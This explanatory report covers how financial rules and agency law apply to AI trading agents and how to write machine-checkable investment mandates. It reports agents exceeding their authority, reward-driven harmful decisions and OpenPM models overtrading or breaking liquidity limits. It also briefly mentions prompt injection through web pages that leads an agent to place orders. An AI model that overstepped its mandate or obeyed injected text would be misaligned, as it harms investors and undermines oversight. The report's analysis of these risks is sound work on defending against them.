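The broker must review at least once a year whether the controls work, and document the review. Its chief executive must then certify that the controls comply with the rule. The rule also requires the broker to check the controls regularly and fix problems promptly, so a broker can't excuse a faulty control by saying that the annual review was months away.

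### Supervision of the people behind the software

American brokers also answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, which the SEC oversees. FINRA Rule 3110 requires a broker to supervise its staff through written procedures, assign each registered person to a supervisor, and have a licensed manager review the firm's trades. The manager can review trades after they are made and can concentrate on the riskier ones.

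Rule 3110 is about people, so FINRA regulates algorithms through those who build and run them. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page lists a 2016 notice on registering staff who design, develop or significantly modify algorithmic trading strategies. For strategies in shares, those primarily responsible for this work and those who supervise it day to day must qualify as securities traders. This is simple enough to apply when one engineer writes an algorithm, but harder with a language-model agent. The employee who writes the prompt may shape the strategy more than any programmer does, and the engineers who trained the model work for another company that FINRA does not regulate. A cautious broker would register the person who controls the agent's prompt and tools.

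FINRA's Notice 15-09, from 2015, recommends practices for algorithmic trading, including testing before release, controls on code changes, and the ability to switch a strategy off quickly. Notice 24-09, from 2024, reminds brokers that existing rules apply to generative AI tools, whether they build or buy them. If a broker uses such a tool in its supervision, its procedures should cover the tool's reliability and accuracy. Both notices are guidance on how to meet binding rules.

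FINRA's 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, was its first annual report with a section on AI agents. In January 2026, FINRA executive Greg Ruppert repeated the report's concerns in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*. An agent may act without human approval or beyond the authority its user meant to give it. Its steps may be hard to trace, and a badly designed reward may lead it to decisions that harm investors or markets. Ruppert listed "trade execution agents", which devise and carry out strategies, among the types that firms were beginning to explore. The post does not say how many firms were doing so, and it expressly creates no new requirements.

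FINRA had not changed its position by the autumn. Its chief information officer, Steve Randich, told a conference on 15 October that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI", according to IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*. He wanted named people at each firm to be accountable for the models and their results, and expected this to matter more as systems become more autonomous.

Rule 15c3-5 and Rule 3110 do not apply to fund managers unless they are also brokers. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 governs most large fund managers. They owe their clients a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put the clients' interests first, and they must have written compliance policies and review them every year. The SEC relied on this act in the Two Sigma case. The act does not require a price check or a kill switch, so a hedge fund whose AI agents pick the trades has more freedom to design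 its controls than the broker that carries its orders.

### Banks: desk limits and model risk

For banks, the Volcker Rule comes close to legally requiring a mandate. It bans banks and their affiliates from short-term trading for their own profit, with exceptions such as market making, which means standing ready to buy and sell so that clients can trade. Under the version adopted in 2019, a bank with a large trading business can use the market-making exception only if it sets limits for each desk. These limits must cover the size and type of the desk's positions, its exposure to risks such as changes in interest rates, and how long it may hold what it buys. The bank must base them on the demand it reasonably expects from clients.

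The bank also needs a procedure for when a desk reaches a limit, and someone must review and approve any trade that would exceed it. If the bank raises the limit, it must analyse the reasons and get an independent review of the analysis. A "trading desk" is a unit of the bank, so these requirements apply whether people or software choose the trades. They do not apply to an independent hedge fund or asset manager.

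American banks have separate guidance on models. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance. The new letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), recommends that banks validate models before use, monitor their performance, and have independent experts challenge them. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving".

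Under the letter, a conventional algorithm that follows fixed rules and has no statistical or financial theory behind it does not count as a model. The footnote excludes language-model agents. A trained portfolio policy is probably in scope, since the letter covers AI that is neither generative nor agentic. But the letter does not define "agentic", and a bank could argue that a policy that sends its own orders is agentic and therefore out of scope.

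The exclusion has limited effect because the guidance sets no enforceable standards even for the models it covers, and the agencies will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against a bank whose poor management of a model breaks the law or amounts to an unsafe practice. Under the footnote, banks are also to use their general risk management to decide what controls an excluded system needs. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that agentic AI is therefore still subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. The agencies planned to ask the industry for information on AI models, but had not yet done so when the consultancy CRA published *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* in July 2026.

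### The European rules

European law is more specific than American law about the software itself. MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer automatically determines such things as an order's timing, price or quantity, with little or no human intervention. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026), this covers almost any role for an algorithm except merely routing an order or processing it after the trade. An investment firm's language-model agent that picks a share and sends the order meets the definition, but an agent probably doesn't if a person considers every proposal it makes and then enters the order.

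Article 17 requires a firm that trades in this way to have resilient systems with suitable limits, prevent erroneous orders, and tell its regulator what it is doing. Member states had to write the article into national law, but the technical standard that supplies the detail, RTS 6, applies directly across the EU.

Before an algorithm trades, RTS 6 requires the firm to test it away from the live market and to have a person chosen by senior management authorise its launch. At first, the firm must restrict the algorithm to a limited number of instruments, venues and orders. The same process applies to each substantial update, and the firm must record who made a change, who approved it and when.

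Once the algorithm is running, the firm needs pre-trade controls, including a range of acceptable prices, maximum order sizes, a cap on the number of messages, and a brake that stops an algorithm after a set number of repeated trades until a member of staff restarts it. The firm may send a blocked order only in exceptional circumstances, and only if risk staff verify it and a designated person authorises it. Citigroup's trader dismissed 711 warnings with a single click, which would not be enough to override such a block.

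The trader in charge and an independent risk team must monitor the algorithm in real time, and their alerts must arrive within five seconds of the event. A five-second delay is still slow for the fastest failures, since Knight was losing around $800,000 every five seconds. The firm must also have a kill function that can immediately cancel its unfilled orders on every venue. RTS 6 does not require it to sell the positions the algorithm has already built up.

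Each year, the firm must assess itself against the standard. The assessment includes a stress test at twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. The risk team writes a report, internal audit checks it, and senior management approves it.

Language-model agents make two parts of this process difficult. Before launch, a firm must show that its algorithm will not behave in unintended ways, but it can test only a sample of the ways a language model might respond to unseen news. The firm must also test updates, which is hard if an outside supplier changes the model without notice. Under RTS 6, the firm is fully responsible for software it buys, so it needs a contract that fixes the model version or guarantees time to test a new one. A trained portfolio policy raises the second problem only when the firm or its supplier retrains it.

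In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national regulators, issued a briefing on supervising algorithmic trading. The briefing (ESMA, 2026) focuses on pre-trade controls, governance, testing and outsourcing, and touches on AI. It is not binding, and firms don't have to explain why they depart from it, according to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. ESMA expects firms to apply pre-trade controls to every order they send to a trading venue.

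According to CMS, a firm that lets a client trade through its electronic connection to the market, known as direct electronic access, bears sole responsibility for compliance if the client is not itself an investment firm under MiFID II. This could matter for a small company whose AI agent trades through such a connection. An ordinary retail customer of an online broker usually does not have direct electronic access in the legal sense, because the broker controls exactly when the order enters the market.

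### Britain and the senior managers regime

Britain kept its own copy of RTS 6 when it left the EU, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) put the substance of Article 17 into its rulebook. The FCA can now amend the British text independently, so a firm that trades in London and Paris has to follow two sets of rules that may diverge.

In August 2025, the FCA reviewed how well trading firms follow these rules, concentrating on firms that trade with their own money. It found that the quality of controls varied. At some firms, the annual self-assessment was incomplete, the records of testing were thin, or compliance staff lacked the technical knowledge to challenge the people who ran the algorithms. The review created no new rules. Compliance staff who cannot assess a conventional algorithm, whose code engineers can read, are unlikely to do better with a language model.

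British law also makes individuals accountable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager at a bank, broker or asset manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The FCA can penalise a manager if the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The FCA has to prove all of this, so a manager is not automatically liable when an algorithm goes wrong.

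A level below, the firm must certify every year that certain staff are fit for their jobs, including those who approve a trading algorithm's launch or material changes to it, or who decide whether it still complies with the rules. An AI desk in London therefore already needs identifiable people who answer for the model's launch and changes. American law has no general equivalent, though the chief executive's certificate under Rule 15c3-5 serves part of the same purpose.

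### Guidance on agents from the Financial Stability Board

The most detailed international guidance on AI agents in finance comes from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. In June 2026 it published a consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The draft's 12 practices are not binding, and the FSB described them as a menu rather than an international standard.

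The FSB found little evidence that anyone used generative AI for fully autonomous trading, though firms were exploring agents that scan the news, generate signals and prepare orders. The finding on autonomous trading only weakly confirms FMSB's, because the FSB cites FMSB's report as its source.

The draft describes several controls that a trading desk could adopt. Firms can give each agent its own identifier, prohibit certain actions, and require human approval for transactions above a set value. They can also log which tools the agent uses at each step, which may reveal that it is trying to access data its task does not need. The FSB also recommends looking for reviewers who approve everything. Its kill switch can either shut the system down completely or gradually return it to human operation.

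In one case study in the draft, a large bank built a machine-learning model for its trading business and expected it to beat the existing, non-AI model. The new model did not consistently do so in tests, and its training data did not represent the data it would receive in use. The bank postponed the new model and kept the old one, which suggests that testing before launch can stop a project even when no rule about AI requires it.

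The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and other firms, supported this approach. It welcomed the FSB's leadership and called the practices well positioned to deal with new risks from agents (GFMA, 2026). As an association of regulated firms, it has an obvious reason to prefer voluntary practices to binding rules.

The FSB published the final version on 15 October and strengthened the passages on agents. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should now set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. The FSB removed the draft's suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and advised firms to recognise that agents do not reason like humans and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. According to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide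 AI Regulation* (2026), the FSB also warns in the final version that what an agent can do may change when it receives new tools or prompts.

The table sorts the main texts by their legal force.

| Text | Whom it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | American brokers with market access | Binding |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | American brokers | Binding |
| FINRA notices, 2026 oversight report and post on agents | American brokers | Guidance |
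| Volcker Rule | Banks and their affiliates | Binding |
| Federal Reserve letter on model risk | Mainly American banks with over $30 billion in assets | Guidance, excludes generative and agentic AI |
| MiFID II Article 17 and RTS 6 | EU investment firms that trade by algorithm | Binding |
| ESMA briefing | EU regulators and the firms they supervise | Guidance |
| British version of RTS 6, senior managers regime | British financial firms | Binding |
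| FCA review of 2025 | British trading firms | Findings, no new rules |
| FSB sound practices | Financial institutions worldwide | Guidance |

### When an order binds the person behind the software

A bad trade can bring a fine from a regulator, and someone also has to pay for the shares. Who pays depends on contract law and the law of agency, which governs how one person can commit another. The person who gives this power is the principal, and the person who uses it is the agent.

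An agent has actual authority to do what the principal has allowed, and apparent authority to do what the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe is allowed. Suppose a human trader with a limit of $10 million per company buys $12 million of one company's shares. The trader lacked actual authority for the purchase, but the firm has to honour it because the firm had put the trader on the desk and the seller did not know about the limit.

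Software is not a legal person, so an "AI agent" is not an agent in the legal sense. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the common law on which American courts often rely, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. American federal law has accepted since 2000 that programs can form contracts, provided their actions are legally attributable to the person bound. The Law Commission of England and Wales raised the idea of legal personality for AI in a 2025 discussion paper but did not recommend it.

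If the software is an instrument, its orders are its user's orders. The user's private limits make little difference to the other side of the trade. If an AI system had bought the same $12 million of shares, the seller would still be entitled to the money, and the breach would be a matter between the firm, its client and perhaps its software supplier. Because a mandate cannot undo a trade in the market, a limit that blocks an order is far more useful than one that only forbids it.

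In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline whose chatbot had misinformed a passenger about fares suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger. The decision doesn't bind other courts and had nothing to do with trading, but a commercial court seems unlikely to be more lenient with a securities firm.

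There are exceptions. An order placed with a stolen password does not normally bind the account's owner, unless the owner's conduct or contract makes the owner responsible. Exchanges can cancel trades at clearly erroneous prices. The other side may also be unable to enforce a trade if it knew the order was a mistake.

The agent's authority is harder to settle when the broker knows about the limit. If a customer enters a $1,000 cap in the broker's settings and the agent still spends $5,000, the customer can argue that the broker knew the agent had no authority to go further. That argument is much weaker if the customer wrote the cap only in a chat with the language model, because the broker never saw it.

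Another difficult case is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads. The law has not settled who is liable for the resulting order. It comes from the customer's own agent with valid credentials, although a stranger caused it. The customer will compare it to theft, and the broker will reply that the customer chose to connect an agent that strangers could manipulate.

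### Quoine v B2C2

The leading judgment on trades between computers is *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), from Singapore's Court of Appeal. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 was a trading firm that used a conventional algorithm to quote prices there.

In April 2017, Quoine failed to update some passwords in its own systems. Its software lost access to outside prices and stopped placing orders, which left very few orders on the exchange. The platform then wrongly calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed money were short of collateral, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer.

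That price came from B2C2, whose programmer had set its algorithm to sell ether for 10 bitcoin each when market data ran out. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for roughly 3,092 bitcoin, some 250 times their value. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the trades, although completed trades were irreversible under its terms. B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew of it. But computers had made the trades without human involvement, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The majority looked to what the programmer knew from when he wrote the program until the trades were made. He had chosen the 10-bitcoin price as a precaution and had not expected it to apply only when a buyer had made a mistake. The court therefore upheld the contracts by four to one.

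The dissenting judge, Lord Mance, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, rather than relying on the programmer's state of mind. Such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. His approach is better suited to AI systems because it does not depend on finding a person who foresaw the trade.

The majority's test worked because B2C2's algorithm was deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same circumstances, and one man had chosen the price. The developers of a trained portfolio policy choose the data and the reward but not the individual price. With a language-model agent, the supplier trained the model, an employee wrote the prompt and perhaps a customer gave the instruction, and possibly none of them considered the trade. The trial judge expressly left open how the law should treat a computer that could be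 said to have a mind of its own.

Courts outside Singapore may find the decision persuasive but are not bound by it. A firm using any of the three kinds of software should not assume that a court will undo a trade its system made at an absurd price because data was missing. The firm will have better evidence of what it knew if it keeps notes on why it chose each fallback price.

### Brokers' terms and the customer's losses

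Retail brokers have tried to settle liability in their contracts. A Robinhood spokesperson told Adoni that customers "are solely responsible for how the agents are built" and for what the agents do. Sophie Gerber, who runs the Australian regulatory reporting company TRAction, agreed that customers who give an agent permission are responsible as though they had acted themselves. She thought an agent's trades would very likely count as valid, even under current terms.

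JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, warned customers in October that giving an agent access to an account involves a "liability transfer", according to *Charles Schwab, JPMorgan Restrict Third-Party AI Agents Over Security Risk* (Pan, 2026). Schwab blocks unauthorised agents that log in with a client's credentials. It plans a controlled connection that would let an outside model read balances or research but not take riskier actions such as moving money.

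The case for the brokers' terms is that the customer is in control and keeps the profits. The customer picks the model, writes the instructions and decides how much money to risk. A broker that only carries out orders has never had to guarantee that the orders are wise. If it had to pay for every agent's bad trades, it would either ban agents or charge other customers for the losses.

The counterargument is that the broker also has a good deal of control, since it decides what the connection allows and can see all the orders arrive. Damian Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, asks whether a broker that supports a particular AI tool implicitly approves it. He also sees a conflict of interest, because a broker that charges per transaction may gain from an agent that trades around the clock even if the customer loses money.

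Contracts also cannot remove a broker's duties under securities law. American law voids any term that makes a customer waive compliance with the Securities Exchange Act or the rules under it. British rules bar firms from excluding their regulatory duties to clients, and the FCA's Consumer Duty requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Carolan expects this duty to make agents more complicated for British brokers than for American ones. Christiana Aristidou, founder of the Hybrid LawTech Firm, told Adoni that "the AI did it" is no defence to inadequate surveillance.

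But customers are not automatically entitled to compensation when a firm breaks a rule. Rule 15c3-5 exists mainly to limit brokers' own exposure, and customers generally cannot sue a broker just for breaking a FINRA rule. British private investors can sue over breaches of many FCA rules, but not over the Consumer Duty. Most American brokers also require customers to take disputes to arbitration, where decisions do not bind later cases, so a clear precedent may take years to emerge.

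Each side probably has the better argument in some cases. If an agent stays within its permissions and picks shares that fall, the customer will struggle to blame the broker. If the agent spends more than a cap the broker promised to enforce, the broker's own control has failed, and a clause making the customer responsible should carry little weight. Cases in between, such as an agent that misreads an instruction and trades 200 times in a day, will depend on what the broker offered and what it could see.

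They will also depend on records. Aristidou expects the decisive question to be whether anyone can reconstruct the customer's original mandate, the data the agent received, the version that acted, and the broker's warnings and blocks. Robinhood told Adoni that its support team can review what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did. The broker could use those logs to defeat a false claim, but they could also prove that it had the information to notice a problem.

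Customers are unlikely to recover a trading loss from the company that made the model. The supplier's terms usually limit its liability. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states had to apply from 9 December 2026, covers software but compensates for injury and damage to property or data, not for a purely financial loss. The European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

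### Rules written for trading agents

As of December 2026, no financial regulator in the United States, the EU or Britain appears to have adopted a binding rule specifically for AI trading agents. The EU's AI Act has no separate category for agents and, as Aristidou notes, does not class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk. She warned that this could change if agents caused market-wide damage.

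American regulators have recently dropped broader proposals on trading technology. In 2020, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission withdrew proposed detailed rules on algorithmic trading in futures and instead adopted general principles for exchanges. In 2025, the SEC withdrew a proposal on conflicts of interest in the predictive technology that brokers and advisers use with investors. Democratic members of the House Financial Services Committee have since written to the SEC's chairman to ask for his view of agentic trading at retail brokers, according to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*. Their letter cites investor protection and the accountability of AI developers but does not propose a rule.

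The most concrete idea so far is "know your agent", modelled on the identity checks that banks make on new customers. Carolan describes a paper on payments, co-authored by the FCA's head of innovation, that raises the possibility. A firm would establish whom the agent acts for, what it may do, how that authority is documented, what records exist and who is liable. A standard form could already cover the first four. Carolan expects liability to be difficult, and a form cannot settle who is liable if the law has not.

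Regulators have preferred to apply existing rules. On 2 November, Poultney (2026) reported in *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say* that four leading regulators had told organisations they remain responsible for the autonomous agents they deploy.

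## How is a mandate written so that software can be held to it?

Mandates for human traders often contain phrases that no program can check. If a client asks for "prudent diversification", a human manager knows roughly what the client wants, or can call to ask. Institutions put the more exact terms in an investment policy statement. This document specifies the permitted asset classes and an allowed range for each, as Yıldız, Chatterji and colleagues explain in *Internalizing Investment Mandates* (2026).

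Even exact-looking terms leave gaps. A limit of "no more than 10% in any one share" leaves unclear whether the 10% is based on yesterday's value or today's, whether orders still waiting in the market count, and whether the manager must sell if a price rise takes the holding to 11%. Software will apply some answer to each of these questions, and a programmer or a language model will choose any answer that the mandate doesn't include.

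Each limit needs a measure, a threshold, a data source, a time for the check and an action if the check fails. Some clauses cannot take this form, so the mandate should name the person who applies them.

### An example mandate

The table sets out a mandate for a desk with $100 million to invest in American shares. The desk is long-only, meaning it can own shares but cannot bet on prices falling. Percentages are of net asset value, which is what the account owns minus what it owes. The numbers are illustrative.

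| Clause | Wording | Who or what applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Beat the S&P 500 index over three-year periods by owning shares. Keep at least 80% of the account in shares | Risk committee; software for the 80% |
| Instruments and venues | Only S&P 500 shares and dollar cash, through two named brokers. No options, futures or short sales | Pre-trade gate |
| Concentration | At most 10% in one company and 30% in one sector, counting unfilled orders | Pre-trade gate |
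| Leverage | No borrowing | Pre-trade gate |
| Trading | At most $2 million per order and $20 million a day | Pre-trade gate |
| Liquidity | No holding above a fifth of the share's average daily trading over the past 20 days | Pre-trade gate |
| Loss | If the account is down 2% since the previous close, cancel open orders and send no more | Kill switch |
| Conduct | No misleading orders, and no coordination with other traders | Surveillance |
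| Escalation | After a stop, the duty risk manager takes over the portfolio and alone can restart trading | Named person |
| Expiry | The mandate ends after 12 months, and every exception has its own end date | Software |
| Amendment | Only the risk committee can change the mandate, in writing | Risk committee; software permissions |

The concentration cap applies to each company rather than each class of share, because some companies have more than one class. Alphabet, which owns Google, has two in the S&P 500, so a cap on each class would let the desk put 20% of the money into Alphabet. Sector limits can also allow more concentration than the client expects. The most widely used classification puts Alphabet and Meta in communications and Amazon among consumer companies. A desk already at its 30% limit for information technology could put another 30% into those three and hold 60% in what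 most people call technology. The mandate must name the classification it uses, and a client who wants to limit technology in the ordinary sense should list the companies.

The $2 million cap on each order stops a typing error or a misread instruction from becoming a huge trade, as happened at Citigroup. It does not limit the total amount traded, so an agent could still replace the whole portfolio with 50 sales and 50 purchases. Under the daily cap, this would take ten days.

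A 2% daily loss is $2 million. The software has to adjust for deposits and withdrawals, or it will count a client's $3 million midday withdrawal as a loss and set off the stop. A 2% market fall, which happens several times in a turbulent year, will also set it off. This is a reason for the stop to halt trading without selling anything, since automatic sales could lock in losses that the market would soon have reversed.

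The purpose and conduct clauses depend most on people. American law, for example, bans spoofing, which is placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone can trade. Software can count cancelled orders, but honest traders also cancel many, so the count alone cannot establish intent. A conventional algorithm or a trained policy cannot read the purpose clause, so its developers must build the purpose into its rules or training reward. A language-model agent can read the clause and may use it in cases that the limits leave open, though only testing can show how reliably it does so.

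Because the mandate has an expiry date, the desk can continue only if someone decides it should. Without one, a mandate that the committee approved for one model in calm markets could remain in force for years because nobody objected.

### The feasible set

Most of the numerical limits in the table restrict what the account may own. Write w for the portfolio, a list of the fractions of the account in each share and in cash. Each rule r has a measure g_r(w), such as the fraction in technology companies, and a threshold τ_r. The feasible set W contains every portfolio that passes all the rules:

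W = {w : g_r(w) ≤ τ_r for every rule r}

A minimum can be written as a maximum. In an account that holds only shares and cash, "at least 80% in shares" is the same as "at most 20% in cash".

Suppose the desk has $9 million in one software company and $28 million in the technology sector as a whole, and it wants to buy another $2 million of the software company. The order is within the order cap, and the sector holding would reach exactly 30%, which is allowed. But the holding in the company would reach 11%, which is over the limit, and breaking one rule is enough to put the new portfolio outside the permitted set.

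Working out the feasible set also shows a client how much freedom the limits leave. With at most 10% in a company, at most 30% in a sector and at least 80% in shares, the desk can comply by holding just eight companies from three sectors. A client who wants 50 holdings would need another rule to require them.

This definition does not cover the order cap or the loss stop, because both depend on more than the current portfolio. The order cap limits the change from one portfolio to the next, and the loss stop depends on what has happened since the previous close. Two desks could own identical shares while only one is allowed to trade. The software that checks each order therefore needs a reliable record of the day's trades, prices and cash movements.

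### From plain language to typed limits

A typed limit states a named measure and a number in a fixed format that a program can apply directly. *OpenPM* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) turns ordinary words into typed limits. It is a test environment in which language models manage a simulated $1 million account of S&P 500 shares, without borrowing or short sales.

The customer can choose one of three preset mandates, each with fixed limits. "Conservative" means at most 5% in one company, at most 30 companies and 10% in cash. "Balanced" means at most 10% in one company and at most 20 companies. "Aggressive" means at most 25% in one company and at most 10 companies.

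A customer can instead write a short description, such as "a cautious retiree". A language model must then fill in the same fixed form and give a confidence score. If the score is low or the text contradicts itself, OpenPM flags the mandate and applies the balanced preset. This process runs once, when the customer sets up the account, so the trading model does not reinterpret the customer's words before each trade.

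The balanced default is reasonable in a simulation but risky with real money. If the model couldn't interpret the retiree's description, the account would get twice the conservative limit per company and lose the 10% cash reserve. A safer default is not to trade until the customer has confirmed the numbers. Confirmation is useful even when the model reports high confidence, because it can still be wrong. The broker could show the customer what the limits allow, such as a quarter of the account in one company. The agreement should state whether the original words or the typed limits prevail if they differ.

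Once OpenPM has the limits, six language-model analysts score up to 50 stocks on price patterns, news, company filings and similar evidence. Another language model, the constructor, reads the scores and proposes a portfolio. A conventional program called the critic then adjusts the proposal to meet the limits. If the constructor proposed 14% in one company under the balanced mandate, the critic would cut the holding to 10%.

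Cai and colleagues examined 90 proposals from five constructor models under the balanced mandate. All 90 kept to both explicit limits before the critic intervened. The largest holding was exactly 10% in 24 of them, which suggests that the explicit limit determined the size of those holdings. The critic still reduced holdings in 37 proposals that exceeded liquidity limits to which the constructors had no direct access. Qwen3-Max and GPT-4o mini produced 33 of those 37.

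The models therefore followed the rules they had been given in numbers, but some broke other rules that had not been given to them that way. This evidence is encouraging but narrow, because all the proposals concerned one decision date and a mandate with two simple caps. Cai and colleagues warn that other models or tighter mandates might not give the same result, so they keep the critic. The test also does not apply to trained portfolio policies, which do not take written instructions.

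A critic that corrects a portfolio lets the desk keep trading, but it can create a position that nobody chose. For example, a hedge fund might buy $5 million of one oil company and short $5 million of another, so that the effects of a change in the oil price roughly cancel out. If a critic cuts only the short sale to $2 million, the fund has a $3 million bet on oil. Correction is fairly safe for a long-only account like OpenPM's, where a cut usually leaves more cash. For linked positions, rejecting the whole proposal is better.

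OpenPM also shows why a mandate needs limits on trading as well as on holdings. In a second experiment, the models could rebalance daily for 44 trading days. GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-Max traded more than 40 times the average value of the account, and trading costs cut their returns by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points. Both beat an S&P 500 fund before costs but trailed it afterwards. The example mandate's daily cap would have limited their trading to 8.8 times the account's value. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held only cash, and Cai and colleagues left it out of the main comparison. An all-cash portfolio satisfies every maximum on shareholdings, so the mandate for a desk that is supposed to invest also needs a minimum.

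### When instructions conflict

Some mandates contain instructions that cannot all be met at once. For example, a client may want a fully invested account with at most eight companies and at most 10% in each, but eight holdings of 10% come to only 80%. Software can check before trading starts whether any portfolio meets all the instructions.

Other conflicts appear only in use. The example desk must keep 80% in shares, but it starts with only cash and can trade at most $20 million a day, so it needs at least four days to comply. A loss stop during that time would delay it further. A mandate to follow an index closely can also conflict with a sector limit. At the end of 2025, information technology companies made up about a third of the S&P 500, so a desk with a 30% sector limit could not have matched the index.

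The mandate should therefore rank the law and the client's limits above the firm's wish to make a profit, and a stop above the requirement to stay invested. If the client and the firm both limit the same measure, the tighter limit applies.

Language-model agents can also confuse instructions with the other text they read, because both arrive in the same form. An analyst's report that urges investors to "buy now" is information, while the same words from the head of the desk may be an instruction. The mandate should list the people who can instruct the agent and the channel they must use. It can let any of them tighten a limit immediately but require the risk committee's approval to loosen one. If the head of the desk tells the agent to "go up to 15% on this one" without that approval, the typed limit stays at 10% and an order above it fails.

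### Changing limits and passive breaches

Some mandates allow more risk in calm markets than in a crisis. One that Yıldız and colleagues wrote for an experiment requires at least 40% in shares when the market is rising and allows at most 30% in a crisis. No portfolio satisfies both rules, so the desk must sell shares when the crisis begins, probably while prices are falling. If the example desk held 80% in shares under such a mandate, it would have to sell $50 million worth. This would take at least 25 orders and run into a third day, so the mandate has to allow time for the sales.

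The mandate also has to define a crisis. An outside measure such as the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply for the S&P 500, is better than the trading agent's own assessment because the agent cannot alter it. The crisis limits might start when the VIX rises above 30 and end only after it has stayed below 25 for ten days. With a single threshold of 30 instead, a week of movement between 29 and 31 could make the desk sell and buy back the same shares several times.

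The mandate also needs a rule for passive breaches. Suppose the desk has $9 million in one company, and the client withdraws $20 million, which the desk raises by selling other shares. The holding rises from 9% to 11.25% of the account. In this situation, European rules for retail funds require a fund to prioritize correcting the breach when it sells, while taking due account of its investors' interests. A person can weigh those aims against each other, but a rule for software must set a deadline. The example mandate could allow ten trading days and ban further purchases of the company in the meantime.

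A badly written gate can make a passive breach impossible to fix. Suppose a price rise takes a holding to $12.5 million in a $100 million account. The order cap allows the desk to sell $2 million at a time, so the first sale would leave the holding at 10.5% of the account. A gate that accepts only orders that leave the portfolio within all its limits would reject this sale because 10.5% is still too high, and the desk could never make the second sale that would fix the breach. While a limit is breached, the gate should accept orders that reduce the excess and don't break another limit.

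### A strategy that passes its risk limit

A desk can keep every holding within its cap, show no VaR and still lose money on average. Consider a strategy that gains $50,000 on 99.5% of days and loses $20 million on the remaining 0.5%. Selling options that pay out only in a market crash can produce results much like this, because the seller collects small premiums almost every day and occasionally owes an enormous sum. The example mandate bans options, but many hedge funds can sell them. The average daily result is

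0.995 × $50,000 − 0.005 × $20,000,000 = −$50,250

Over a year of 250 trading days, the expected loss is about $12.6 million. But the 99% VaR shows no loss, because the strategy loses money on fewer than 1% of days.

A good track record would not reveal the problem either. If each day is independent, the chance of 250 days without a loss is 0.995^250, or about 29%. In such a year, the desk would make $12.5 million, and a manager with a 20% performance fee would collect $2.5 million. A trained policy could also learn this strategy if its training data contained no crash, because selling the options would look profitable every time.

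The 2% loss stop offers little protection against a loss that comes in a single jump. It would trigger when a $100 million account had lost $2 million, but the account might lose more than that before the desk could react.

Expected shortfall is a better measure because it averages the results on the worst days. Among the strategy's worst 1% of days, half lose $20 million and half gain $50,000, so the expected shortfall is $9.975 million, far above a $2 million limit. But the result depends on the share of days averaged. Yıldız and colleagues use the worst 5%, and only one in ten of those days loses money. The expected shortfall is then $1.955 million, just within the limit.

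Expected shortfall also depends on an estimate of how often losses occur. If the risk staff use only the past year's results, they have a 29% chance of seeing no loss, in which case their estimate will show none. A stress-loss limit avoids this weakness because it does not depend on probability. The risk committee chooses an event, such as a one-day fall of 20% in share prices, as happened in October 1987. Software calculates the portfolio's loss in that event and rejects the portfolio if the loss exceeds a set amount, perhaps $5 million for a desk that sells options. A long-only desk needs a higher limit, since a fully invested $100 million account would lose about $20 million. The limit protects the desk only against the events the committee includes, so it should choose several.

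### Crowded positions

Every limit so far applies to a single desk, but some harms arise only when many desks act alike. A $10 million holding in a company whose shares trade $200 million a day easily meets the example's liquidity rule. If 50 desks at different firms have the same mandate and make the same choice, together they hold $500 million of the shares, equal to two and a half days of all trading in that company. Each desk would still meet the rule, but they could not all sell quickly.

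The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) warned that AI could make this kind of crowding more common. Many firms might use the same few models or datasets, or their own models might gradually become alike. If they had also borrowed to buy the same assets, a shock could force them to sell together and drive prices down further. The Bank pointed out that a firm may not consider the combined effect of its own sales and everyone else's. The review *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) notes that markets can work well with individually naive traders if their mistakes are independent, but agents that share a model or training data may make the same mistakes.

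OpenPM offers a little evidence on this point. The five models that constructed its portfolios came from four developers, yet the average overlap between any two portfolios was 0.56. Overlap here is the number of companies in both portfolios divided by the number in either. For two portfolios of 20 companies, that means about 14 in common, compared with about eight if each were chosen at random from a list of 50. But the models all received the same analysts' scores, which real competitors would not normally share. The experiment therefore shows that shared evidence can lead different models to similar portfolios, but it does not measure how crowded markets are today.

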